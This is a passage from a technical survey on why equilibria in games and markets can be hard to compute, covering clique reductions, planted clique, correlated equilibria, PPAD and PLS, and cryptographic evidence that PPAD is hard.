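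A small change also makes it hard to decide whether a game has only one equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel give each player one more strategy. A player who chooses it is guaranteed a payoff of r, and the other player loses M unless they choose it too. It is always an equilibrium for both players to choose this strategy, and it is the only one unless the graph has a clique of k vertices. For the five-vertex graph, there is another equilibrium when k = 3 but not when k = 4.

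### Even a rough approximation of the best is hard

Gilboa and Zemel's result does not settle whether an equilibrium nearly as good as the best is easy to find. Payoffs should not be negative when we compare welfare by ratios, so we can add 45 to every payoff in the example, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. The good equilibrium then gives each player about 46.02 and the poor one gives each player 45, so an algorithm that returned the poor one would be within about 2% of the best.

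Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, widen this gap with a reduction from satisfiability. For a formula with n variables, each player's strategies are the literals (a variable or its negation), the variables, the clauses and one extra strategy, f. The payoffs work as follows:

- Two literals pay n − 1 each, unless one is the negation of the other, in which case they pay n − 4.
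- Against a literal, a variable pays n if the literal belongs to a different variable and 0 if it belongs to this one. The player of the literal gets n − 4.
- Against a literal, a clause pays n if it does not contain the literal and 0 if it does. The player of the literal again gets n − 4.
- Against anything else, f pays n − 1 and leaves the other player with 0. If both play f, each gets a small amount ε.
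- All other combinations pay n − 4 each.

Consider the formula "(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", which is true when both variables are true or both are false. If both players choose between the literals "x₁" and "x₂" with equal probability, each gets 1. A player who switched to either variable or either clause would get 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, so this is an equilibrium. If the players instead choose between "x₁" and "not x₂", the second clause is false. It contains neither literal, so a player who switched to it would get 2, and this is not an equilibrium. The variables keep the probabilities equal, because if one player always chose "x₁", the other could get 2 by playing the variable x₂.

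Every satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium with total welfare 2(n − 1). The only other equilibrium is for both players to play f, with total welfare 2ε, and ε can be as small as we like. With ten variables, the best equilibrium's total welfare might be 18 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.001 if it isn't. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best equilibrium's welfare. The same is true for the worse-off player's payoff and for a particular player's payoff.

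The reduction also shows that it is NP-complete to decide

- whether a game has more than one equilibrium
- whether any equilibrium uses a given strategy, or avoids it
- whether any equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other
- whether there is an equilibrium that no group of players can upset to the benefit of all its members.

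Counting the equilibria is harder still, since there is one more equilibrium than there are satisfying assignments. The second question on the list matters for software that solves games. Several algorithms guess which strategies the players use and then solve for the probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that it is NP-hard to tell whether such an algorithm can safely consider only guesses that include a particular strategy.

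Finding the best equilibrium is also hard in markets with prices. Deng and Huang's *On Complexity of Market Equilibria with Maximum Social Welfare* studies markets whose traders want goods in fixed proportions. Its reduction from Clique encodes the graph in these proportions, again with slightly more than 1 for a vertex paired with itself. For the five-vertex graph and k = 3, the market has ten traders and an easily described equilibrium with a total utility of 10/3. An equilibrium with a total of 15/16 or less exists exactly when the graph has a triangle, so finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard. Adding two traders reverses the ranking, because one of them needs a good that the original ten use up in proportion to their utility, and gains more than they lose when they use less of it. Finding the best equilibrium is therefore NP-hard too.

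### Approximate equilibria and planted cliques

These proofs concern exact equilibria. Gilboa and Zemel's target in the example exceeds 1 by only 1/45, while the payoffs go down to −45. Rescaling the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1 reduces this margin to 1/2,025, and it shrinks further as the graph grows. We could not detect a clique from an equilibrium in which players ignore gains of, say, 0.01.

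A better gadget is unlikely to prove that finding an approximate equilibrium with near-best welfare is NP-hard. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for approximate equilibria, and Hazan and Krauthgamer, in *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?*, note that it also works for this task. For two players with N strategies each, it takes N^O(log N/ε²) steps to find an ε-approximate equilibrium whose welfare is at most ε below the best. If the task were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Even the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is far slower than that. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives its running time for 3-SAT as roughly exp(n/√log n).

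Hazan and Krauthgamer therefore needed a source problem that seems hard but has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and they chose planted clique. The problem starts with a random graph on n vertices, in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. A hidden set of k vertices is then chosen and all its members are joined to one another. The task is to find this set. The largest clique in a random graph has about 2 log₂ n vertices, so a larger planted clique will almost certainly be the largest in the graph. Exhaustive search over sets of about 2 log₂ n vertices takes quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n).

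In their game, players again name vertices, and each gets 1 if the two are adjacent or identical. Many extra strategies replace the traps. Each earns 12 against a random sixteenth of the vertices, at the other player's expense, and 0 against the rest. Against a player who chooses at random within the planted clique, an extra strategy earns about 12/16, or 3/4, on average, less than the 1 that both players get by staying in the clique. But if a player chooses among at most 200 log n vertices, some extra strategy almost certainly earns 12 against every one of them.

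In an approximate equilibrium with high welfare, both players must therefore spread their choices widely and still name adjacent vertices most of the time. From such an equilibrium, an algorithm can extract two sets of 200 log n vertices with at least 3/5 of the possible edges between them. By chance, only about half of the pairs would have edges, so sets this large and dense must overlap heavily with the planted clique, and the algorithm can recover the rest of the clique. The game needs no bonus for naming the same vertex, because a random graph almost never contains a large bipartite graph as dense as the one that caused the problem above.

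Hazan and Krauthgamer conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding 1/600-approximate equilibria with welfare within 1/600 of the best could also be used to find planted cliques of C log n vertices in polynomial time. They did not try to keep the constants small. With logarithms to base 2, each player has n^802 strategies and C is about 3.7 million, so the theorem describes how running time grows, not the difficulty of any game someone could write down. Lorenz Minder and Dan Vilenchik later reduced the clique size to just over 2 log n, although their version only detects the clique rather than finding it.

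Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, found that when payoffs are between 0 and 1, the difficulty of finding an approximate equilibrium with high welfare changes sharply at a tolerance of 1/2. At 1/2, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with welfare at least as high as that of the best exact equilibrium. For any tolerance below 1/2, finding one with near-optimal welfare is as hard as finding a planted clique of C log n vertices. Without the welfare requirement, a polynomial-time algorithm was already known for a tolerance of 0.3393.

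Their reduction gives the players slightly more than 1/2 for adjacent vertices, and the extra strategies give 0 or 1. If one player relied on only a few vertices, the other could raise its payoff from about 1/2 to 1. A tolerance below 1/2 rules this out, so the players must spread their choices, as before. The argument fails at a tolerance of 1/2. With different payoffs, the same construction shows that it is hard to find an approximate equilibrium with an average payoff of even 0.01 per player in a game that has an exact equilibrium with an average payoff of 0.99. Finding a second approximate equilibrium that differs clearly from the first is also as hard as planted clique. Austrin and colleagues attribute the hardness to the added requirements, so they warn against reading these results as evidence that approximate equilibria in general are hard to find.

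All these results assume that planted clique is hard, which does not follow from P differing from NP. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that after decades of work nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for planted cliques of size well below √n. In a graph with a million vertices, the gap between 2 log₂ n and √n runs from about 40 to 1,000. Researchers have shown that several broad families of algorithms fail in this gap, including those that compute low-degree polynomials of the graph's edges. For sum-of-squares algorithms, the proofs cover most of the gap but not all. Kunisky and Mao's algorithms, from September 2026, are faster than earlier ones but still find only cliques of order √n. For example, finding a clique of 0.332√n vertices now takes about n^2.37 steps instead of n³.

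The conjecture is thus still open and well supported. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month later does not by itself give a way to find planted cliques. It did, however, undercut a quasi-polynomial lower bound for near-optimal approximate equilibria that Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein had derived from the hypothesis.

### With a mediator, the best equilibrium is easy to find

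In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed a different kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a strategy profile from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player only its own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given the advice it received and assuming that the others obey.

Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each sends a small or a large herd. If both send small herds, each gets 6. If only one sends a large herd, that herder gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both send large herds, they ruin the pasture and get nothing. In a pure Nash equilibrium, one herd is large and the other small, and the herders' payoffs total 9. The game also has a mixed equilibrium with a total of about 9.3.

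Suppose the mediator recommends small herds to both with probability a, a small herd to the first and a large one to the second with probability b, the reverse with probability c, and large herds to both with probability d. The first herder follows advice to send a small herd if 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, and advice to send a large one if 7c ≥ 6c + 2d. The second herder's conditions are the same with b and c exchanged. The mediator wants to maximize the expected total payoff, 12a + 9b + 9c. The best choice is a = 1/2, b = c = 1/4 and d = 0, which gives 10.5.

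Every condition here, as in larger games, is a linear inequality in the probabilities. Maximizing a linear quantity under linear inequalities is called linear programming, and it takes polynomial time. In a Nash equilibrium, the players must also randomize independently, so the probability of each profile is a product of unknowns and the problem is no longer linear.

In Gilboa and Zemel's game on the bipartite graph, suppose a mediator picks one of the six vertices at random and recommends it to player 1. With probability 1/3 it recommends the same vertex to player 2, and otherwise it recommends one of the three adjacent vertices at random. If both follow the recommendations, each gets 1 + 1/54. Setting a trap on the vertex they were told to name would give a player 1, and every other deviation yields less. The players therefore reach the target even though the graph has no triangle, so a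 good correlated equilibrium does not reveal a clique.

Gilboa and Zemel showed that linear programming also answers most of their other questions about correlated equilibria, including uniqueness. The exception is whether there is an equilibrium in which each player uses at most a given number of strategies, which remains NP-hard to decide. Linear programming needs a variable for every strategy profile, which is fine for two players, but the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, note that maximizing welfare is typically NP-hard again when a game has a short description instead of a full table of payoffs.

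### Learning does not reach good welfare quickly

Players don't need a mediator if they play the same game many times and learn from the results. A player's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round. If each player's average regret falls towards zero, their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which no player gains by ignoring all advice and always playing one fixed strategy. With a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights, two players with n strategies each get within ε of such an equilibrium after about (log n)/ε² rounds, but the welfare there may be poor.

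Anagnostides and colleagues asked how many rounds the players need if the welfare must also be close to the best possible. The two players randomize independently in each round, so T rounds produce a mixture of T independent pairs of strategies. If T is 1, a coarse correlated equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium, and Gilboa and Zemel's theorem shows that finding the best one is hard. If T is n, the mixture can represent any joint distribution, and the best one can be found by linear programming. They proved that the problem remains NP-hard when T is n^(1−δ), for any constant δ above zero, if the permitted errors shrink like a power of 1/n.

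The proof extends the Clique game. Suppose the graph has a clique of four vertices, k is 4 and there are two rounds. The players can both choose between vertices 1 and 2 in one round and between 3 and 4 in the other. They name the same vertex half the time instead of a quarter, so they collect the bonus more often. Over the two rounds, each player names each vertex with an average probability of 1/4, so a player who always set a trap on one vertex would expect an average payoff of only 4 × 1/4 = 1 per round.

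More rounds thus allow higher welfare, but an algorithm can then extract only a smaller clique from near-optimal play, with about k/T vertices for T rounds. This is still enough for the proof, because David Zuckerman showed that finding a clique within a factor of n^(1−δ) of the largest is NP-hard.

The result holds even if the players know the whole game and coordinate fully, because it limits what they can compute. For larger errors, Anagnostides and colleagues show that if the planted clique conjecture is true, finding near-optimal play for a constant number of rounds takes n^Ω(log n) time, even if a small constant error is allowed.

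Whether n rounds is practical depends on how often the auction runs. Firms with 1,000 possible bids play 1,000 rounds in about an hour if they meet every few seconds, but would need 10,000 years if they bid for radio licences once a decade. Even after n rounds, ordinary learning is not guaranteed to find the best outcome. The players can reach it by following a plan computed by linear programming, but then they need a coordinator again.

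### Selecting an equilibrium for the agents

Gilboa and Zemel had this sort of coordinator in mind. If the players negotiate an equilibrium, or an adviser suggests one to them, somebody has to compute it. The designer who allocates three houses by lot has this task, with few enough profiles to find all the pure equilibria and recommend the best. In a large game with no special structure, the designer cannot expect to find the best equilibrium, or even to learn whether the one the agents have reached is worth at least half as much as the best.

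The designer would not have to choose between equilibria if the rules were changed so that only one remained, but checking that only one remains is also hard in general. The designer can act as a mediator if the game is small enough to write out in full and the agents trust advice they receive in private. Even then, the mediator can only recommend what the agents are willing to do. In the house game, no mediator can achieve the assignment worth 16, because Ann would rather be at house 2 than at house 3, even if both others were also at house 2.

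A designer picks the rules, and so can avoid the games used in the hardness proofs. Those games contain traps and clause strategies that no sensible auction would include. In the congestion games with altruists from the first section, for example, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best pure equilibrium whenever one exists.

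## Why can an equilibrium be hard to find when one always exists?

A designer who cannot find the best equilibrium might settle for any equilibrium. If agents can randomize, Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. Theorists therefore can't prove hardness as in the Schelling reduction, by constructing a game that has an equilibrium exactly when a graph contains a clique. Yet nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an equilibrium of every two-player game, so theorists needed another way to explain the difficulty.

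### Why the search is probably not NP-hard

Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is NP-hard only if NP equals coNP. Roughgarden begins his explanation of the proof by supposing that satisfiability can be reduced to finding an equilibrium.

1. The reduction turns any formula into a game. It also turns any equilibrium of that game back into a satisfying assignment or, if there is none, the answer "no".
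2. Take a formula that no assignment satisfies. Its game still has an equilibrium, including one with probabilities short enough to write down.
3. The reduction has to turn this equilibrium into "no", because there is no satisfying assignment to return.
4. The equilibrium is therefore a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone who doubts it can rebuild the game, check the equilibrium and translate it back, all in polynomial time.

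If satisfiability could be reduced to finding any equilibrium, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. Gilboa and Zemel's reduction avoids this conclusion because it applies to finding an equilibrium with high payoffs, which may not exist.

The same argument applies to any problem whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. These problems form the class TFNP. Factoring is one of them. Every whole number has a factorization into primes, but there is no publicly known fast method for finding it on an ordinary computer.

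TFNP does not seem to have a hardest problem with which equilibrium search could be compared. In the 1990s Papadimitriou proposed dividing TFNP by the kind of argument that proves a solution exists. Two of the resulting classes, PPAD and PLS, cover most of the equilibrium problems in this field.

### End-of-Line and PPAD

Take a graph whose edges have directions, and in which each vertex has at most one edge coming in and at most one going out. Such a graph consists of separate lines and loops, and perhaps some isolated vertices. In the End-of-Line problem, vertex 0 is the start of a line, and the task is to find any other end of a line, whether a first vertex or a last one. Here is an example with eight vertices:

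| Vertex | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 5 | none | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |
| Previous | none | 4 | 5 | 6 | none | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The line from 0 runs through 5 and 2 to 7. A second line runs from 4 to 1, and vertices 3 and 6 form a loop. The correct answers are 7, 4 and 1.

With a table like this, the problem is trivial. But a real instance replaces the table with two short programs, one that computes the next vertex and one that computes the previous vertex. If each vertex has a 300-bit name, there can be 2^300 vertices, far more than any computer could list. A solution must exist because the line from vertex 0 has to end somewhere. It can't run into itself without giving some vertex a second incoming edge or giving vertex 0 a first one. But following the line to its end may take an exponential number of steps, and nobody knows a general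 shortcut.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. It matters that End-of-Line accepts any end as a solution, because finding the end of the particular line that starts at 0 is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

### A path that leads to an equilibrium

An algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 shows why the problem of finding an equilibrium in a two-player game belongs to PPAD. Suppose two street vendors each choose between a pitch in the north of a town and one in the south. Vendor 1 is well known and gains from being near vendor 2, earning 3 if both are in the north, 2 if both are in the south and 1 if they are apart. Vendor 2 earns 2 alone in the north, 1 alone in the south and nothing if they share a pitch. There is no pure equilibrium, because vendor 1 gains by moving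 whenever they are apart and vendor 2 gains by moving whenever they are together.

A strategy is settled if its player doesn't use it or has no better one. In an equilibrium, all four strategies are settled. The algorithm starts from an artificial state in which neither vendor plays anything, so all four strategies are unused and therefore settled. It then lets one strategy, here vendor 1's north, become unsettled and keeps the other three settled throughout.

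| Step | Vendor 1's probability of north | Vendor 2's probability of north | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not playing yet | Vendor 2's south |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Vendor 1's south |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | Vendor 2's north |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Vendor 1's north |

At each step, the player whose strategy has just become a best response shifts probability to it until another strategy becomes a best response. After step 4, vendor 1's north is also settled, so the algorithm has reached an equilibrium, where vendor 1 expects 5/3 from either pitch and vendor 2 expects 2/3.

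In each intermediate state, exactly one strategy is both unused and a best response. Its player can start to use it, or the other player can change their mix so that it is no longer a best response. One of these moves leads forward along the line and the other leads back. Only the artificial start and the equilibria have a single neighbour, so they are the ends of the lines. (In larger games a step can also end when a probability falls to zero, and the algorithm needs a rule for ties.) A computer can work out any state's neighbours and the direction of the line from the payoffs, which is all that End-of-Line requires. However, Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which the walk takes exponentially many steps.

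With three or more players, the argument uses a fixed-point theorem. Nash's proof uses a continuous function that adjusts each player's mixed strategy towards better replies, so the equilibria are the profiles it leaves unchanged. In two dimensions, such a function maps a triangle into itself. We can cut the triangle into many small ones and colour each corner red, blue or green according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a small triangle has corners of all three colours, the function moves them in conflicting directions, so by continuity it can hardly move any of them far. To find such a triangle, we walk from one small triangle to the next, crossing only edges with one red end and one blue end. Each triangle we enter either has a green third corner, which ends the search, or has exactly one other red-blue edge, through which we leave, so the walk never branches and is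 also a line.

This method finds approximate equilibria, though the error can be exponentially small. Roughgarden notes that computing an exact equilibrium with three or more players appears to be strictly harder than any problem in PPAD, based on a proof by Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis. One obstacle is that the probabilities in such an equilibrium may all be irrational.

### Arithmetic made of incentives

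Membership in PPAD only limits how hard the problem can be. Showing that it is among the hardest in the class requires translating End-of-Line into a game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou did this for four players in 2005. They first drew the lines of an End-of-Line instance as curves inside a cube and defined a function that pushes points along the curves, so that only points near an end stay where they are. They then built a game whose players have to compute this function.

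Each player in this game has two strategies, 0 and 1, and the player's probability of playing 1 represents a number. A multiplication gadget has two input players, A and B, an output player, C, and a referee. Suppose A plays 1 with probability 0.6 and B plays 1 with probability 0.5. The referee can bet on the inputs, which pays 1 if A and B both play 1, or on the output, which pays 1 if C plays 1. C wants to play 1 when the referee bets on the inputs and 0 when it bets on the output.

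If C played 1 with probability above 0.3, the referee would always bet on the output, and C would then prefer to play 0. Below 0.3, the referee would always bet on the inputs, and C would then prefer to play 1. In equilibrium, C must therefore play 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Similar gadgets add and compare numbers. The comparison gadget can give any answer when its inputs are nearly equal, so the construction computes the function at many nearby points and averages the results.

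The probabilities of three of the players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. The gadgets compute where the function sends this point and feed the result back to the same players. These players can be in equilibrium only if the function leaves the point fixed, so any equilibrium can be used to find an end of a line.

The resulting game has many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. To reduce the number to four, the proof divides them into groups and gives each group one representative, who chooses a member of the group and a strategy for that member. The representatives also play a high-stakes side game in which some win when the chosen members have the same number and others win when the numbers differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, they have to spread their choices almost evenly, so no member is neglected.

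Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon reduced the number of players to two. One representative acts for all the players who hold numbers, and the other acts for all the referees. The multiplication gadget no longer works, because its referee needs to see A and B at the same time, and their shared representative picks only one of the players it represents at a time. Addition still works, because a referee's expected payoff is a sum of separate payments. Chen and Deng's construction doesn't need to multiply two variables, because addition, multiplication by constants and comparison are enough.

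These early proofs required exponentially small errors because the curves ran through a cube with an extremely fine grid. Chen, Deng and Teng replaced the cube with a space of many dimensions and only a few grid positions along each. This let them prove that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete even if ε shrinks only like a power of 1/n, where n is the number of strategies. Other researchers have since used PPAD to measure the difficulty of finding equilibria in markets and auctions.

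### When selfish improvement always stops

In many allocation games, a pure equilibrium always exists for a simpler reason: some quantity rises whenever an agent improves its own position. *Equilibrium Analysis of Customer Attraction Games* (Deng, Gan and colleagues, 2023) studies such a game among online content providers. Each provider chooses a topic, and each topic attracts certain customers. Providers of equal weight that attract the same customer share that customer equally.

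For example, suppose 12 people like only football, 6 like only cooking and 6 like both. Three providers all make videos about football, so each gets 18/3 = 6 viewers. If one of them switches to cooking, she gets all 6 who like only cooking and a third of the 6 who like both, for a total of 8. The other two now get 12/2 + 6/3 = 8 each, and no provider gains by switching.

Suppose we give each customer a score of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/c, where c is the number of providers who attract that customer, or 0 if there are none. The sum of these scores is a potential function, like the one for variety-seeking agents who swap places. It is 33 when all three providers choose football and 35 after one has left. The increase of 2 equals the mover's gain, and the two are equal for every move. A provider who becomes the c-th to attract a customer gains 1/c of that customer and adds 1/c to the potential, and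 leaving reverses both. Rosenthal's theorem about congestion games relies on a potential of the same kind.

PLS is the class of problems in which each candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbouring candidates, and the task is to find a candidate that no neighbour beats. A computer can produce a first candidate, calculate any candidate's score, and either find a better neighbour or determine that there is none, all in polynomial time. Repeatedly moving to a better neighbour eventually leads to a solution, but if the scores have n digits, the number of moves may be exponential in n. Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class. Roughgarden stresses that agents who keep making selfish improvements may therefore need an enormous number of moves to reach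 an equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues prove that the content-provider game is PLS-complete by reducing local max-cut to it. In local max-cut, the task is to divide the vertices of a weighted graph into two sides so that moving any single vertex would not increase the total weight of the edges between the sides. If the weights are small whole numbers, moving vertices one at a time to raise the total soon reaches such a division. The problem is hard only when some weights are exponentially large, so the simplest version of the provider game, in which each customer counts as 1, seems not to be hard.

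The reduction avoids this problem by using the way providers share customers. It represents each vertex by a provider with two topics, one for each side. For each edge, it creates two customers, one attracted by both providers' first topics and the other by both second topics. Each of these customers also has d other providers who can't change topic. Putting the two vertices on opposite sides then raises the potential by 1/(d+1) − 1/(d+2), compared with putting them on the same side. Adding and subtracting such differences can produce any fraction with a small denominator, and combining a few of these fractions can produce much smaller ones. For example, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 − 1 = 1/30. Combining fractions whose denominators are the first ten primes, 2 to 29, can produce any multiple of 1/6,469,693,230. A modest number of ordinary customers can therefore represent a huge weight.

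The hardness holds even if all the providers have equal weight and the same choice of topics, but it depends on providers moving for tiny gains. If a provider moves only to raise its audience by more than 5%, and the one with the most to gain always moves first, then 20 providers competing for 1,000 customers will stop after at most about 1.4 million moves. This bound grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Deng and colleagues also show that in every pure equilibrium, the providers together attract at least half as many customers as they would with the best possible choice of topics.

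If providers have different weights and divide customers in proportion to them, there may be no pure equilibrium. Deng and colleagues give an example with weights 4, 1 and 1, in which the third provider has only one topic. The first two always have exactly one group of customers in common, whichever topics they choose. The first provider gets 2.4 customers if the third doesn't attract that group and 2.33 if it does, while the second gets 1.2 and 1.33. Their preferences are therefore opposed, and either can always change the outcome by switching topics, so no choice of topics is an equilibrium. Using this example as a gadget, Deng and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, even if only one provider has a different weight from the rest. If providers differ only in their available topics, or customers only in their value, the game still has a potential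 function and therefore a pure equilibrium.

### Problems that belong to both classes

Some problems have both kinds of existence proof. Local improvement can find a pure equilibrium in a congestion game, and a pure equilibrium is a special case of a mixed one. Finding an equilibrium, pure or mixed, to within a tiny error is therefore in both PLS and PPAD, so it may be easier than finding a pure one.

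Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that the problems in both PPAD and PLS are exactly those in CLS, a class that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had defined for local search over continuous quantities. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is CLS-complete, and so among the hardest problems in CLS, when two teammates with identical payoffs face a single opponent. The problem becomes PPAD-complete when each team has three players and both teams must play the same way.

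The overlap also contains supermodular games, in which each agent wants to raise its own action when others raise theirs, as firms often do with prices. If all firms start at the lowest price and repeatedly move to their best response, prices only go up, so they must stop at a pure equilibrium. But with a million possible prices this can take millions of steps, even though each price fits in 20 bits. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) studies an equivalent problem and shows that any of several cryptographic assumptions rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The strongest of these assumptions imply that solving the problem takes at least quasi-polynomial time.

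### The evidence that PPAD is hard

A PPAD-completeness result is weaker evidence of difficulty than an NP-completeness result. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, but PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ. Theorists have therefore looked for other evidence that PPAD is hard.

An algorithm that can run the two programs of an End-of-Line instance but cannot read their code provably needs exponentially many runs in the worst case. This rules out fast methods that only explore the graph, but another algorithm might use the code to find a solution faster. Cryptography provides evidence against a fast algorithm of this kind, because the security of some systems depends on nobody being able to extract useful information from a program's code.

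The usual approach turns a long calculation into a line. *PPAD-Hardness via Iterated Squaring Modulo a Composite* (Choudhuri, Hubacek and colleagues, 2019) starts from repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a number N. With N = 77 and a starting value of 3, this gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can jump far ahead in the sequence, but if N is the product of two large unknown primes, the fastest known method is to do the squarings one by one. The last vertex of the line contains the final result.

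Each vertex must also contain a proof that its value is correct. Otherwise someone could write down a false value, which would start or end a separate line and so give an easy solution. The construction produces these proofs with a random oracle, an idealized random function that everyone can consult. In practice, programmers use a hash function instead.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen, 2015) gave the first result of this kind. It assumed the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. *Revisiting the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan, 2015) needed only a weaker form of the assumption. Cryptographers had only candidate constructions of such obfuscation at the time, but they have since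 built it from better-studied assumptions.

More recent proofs use lattice problems such as learning with errors (LWE), where the task is to recover secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) assumes that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, while an earlier proof needed LWE to resist much slower attacks as well. However, the 2025 proof also assumes that certain computations with limited memory are hard on average. Batziou and colleagues list further results, including one from 2026 by Arka Rai Choudhuri based on the Short Integer Solution problem (SIS), where the task is to find a small combination of given vectors that adds up to zero modulo some number. Another uses the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns powers of a number in a finite group.

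| Assumption | PPAD-hardness proved by | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation and one-way permutations | Garg and colleagues | No published attack by an ordinary computer on the best-founded constructions |
| Repeated squaring and a random oracle | Choudhuri and colleagues | No published shortcut for an ordinary computer; a large quantum computer could factor N |
| Diffie–Hellman, in a strong form | Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan | No published attack strong enough to refute it by an ordinary computer; a large quantum computer would break it |
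| LWE and hard computations with limited memory | Chen and colleagues | LWE unaffected by the lattice attack of November 2026 |
| SIS | Choudhuri | Unaffected by the same attack |

That attack is a quantum algorithm by Anthropic. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two structured relatives of LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is too slow to be practical. The PPAD results use plain LWE and SIS, which lack the algebraic structure that the attack exploits. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attacks on systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. In any case, the claim that PPAD lies outside P concerns ordinary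 computers, so a quantum attack would not refute it.

The assumptions in the table differ enough that one breakthrough would probably not refute them all. Still, most of them are stronger than the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has shown that one-way functions alone make PPAD hard. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, November 2026) came closer. It proves that if everyone has access to a random oracle, one can efficiently generate End-of-Line instances that no algorithm making polynomially many queries solves with more than negligible probability. The result needs no further assumption, and it extends to the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS.

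Earlier cryptographic proofs all produced lines with a unique end and a potential that rises along the line. Fleming and colleagues had to use a different construction because, as they also showed, polynomially many queries are enough to solve such instances in their setting if computation between queries is not counted. Their theorem therefore adds largely independent evidence. This evidence is limited because the theorem relies on an oracle, while a real hash function is a program whose code an algorithm can read. It is still unknown whether a standard cryptographic assumption could replace the oracle.

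None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm for 3-SAT does not make LWE easier to solve either, since writing an LWE problem as a formula takes so many variables that the algorithm would be slower than guessing the secret. PPAD-ETH, the corresponding hypothesis for PPAD, is much stronger than the claim that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm, and it remains open.

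## Which allocation mechanisms have equilibria that are hard to compute?

If PPAD is as hard as this evidence suggests, designers need to know which mechanisms have equilibria that are hard to compute. A small change in what the buyers want, or in who sets the price they pay, is often enough to make an easy problem hard.

### Matching, and markets with linear utilities

The outcome of deferred acceptance is easy to compute. In the one-to-one version, each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital tentatively keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to the next hospital on their lists. The process stops when no hospital rejects anyone. The result is stable because a doctor who prefers another hospital to her own must already have applied there and been rejected for someone that hospital liked better. Hospitals only replace a doctor with one they like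 more, so that hospital still prefers the doctor it has. The process takes polynomial time because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice.

Equilibria are also easy to compute in some markets with prices. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets on divisible goods. A buyer's utility is linear if every unit of a good is worth the same to her, however much she already has. *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two buyers, each with $10, and two goods, with one unit of each. Buyer 1 values the goods at 10 and 3 per unit, and buyer 2 values them at 3 and 10. At the market equilibrium, each good costs $10 and each buyer buys all of the good she values more.

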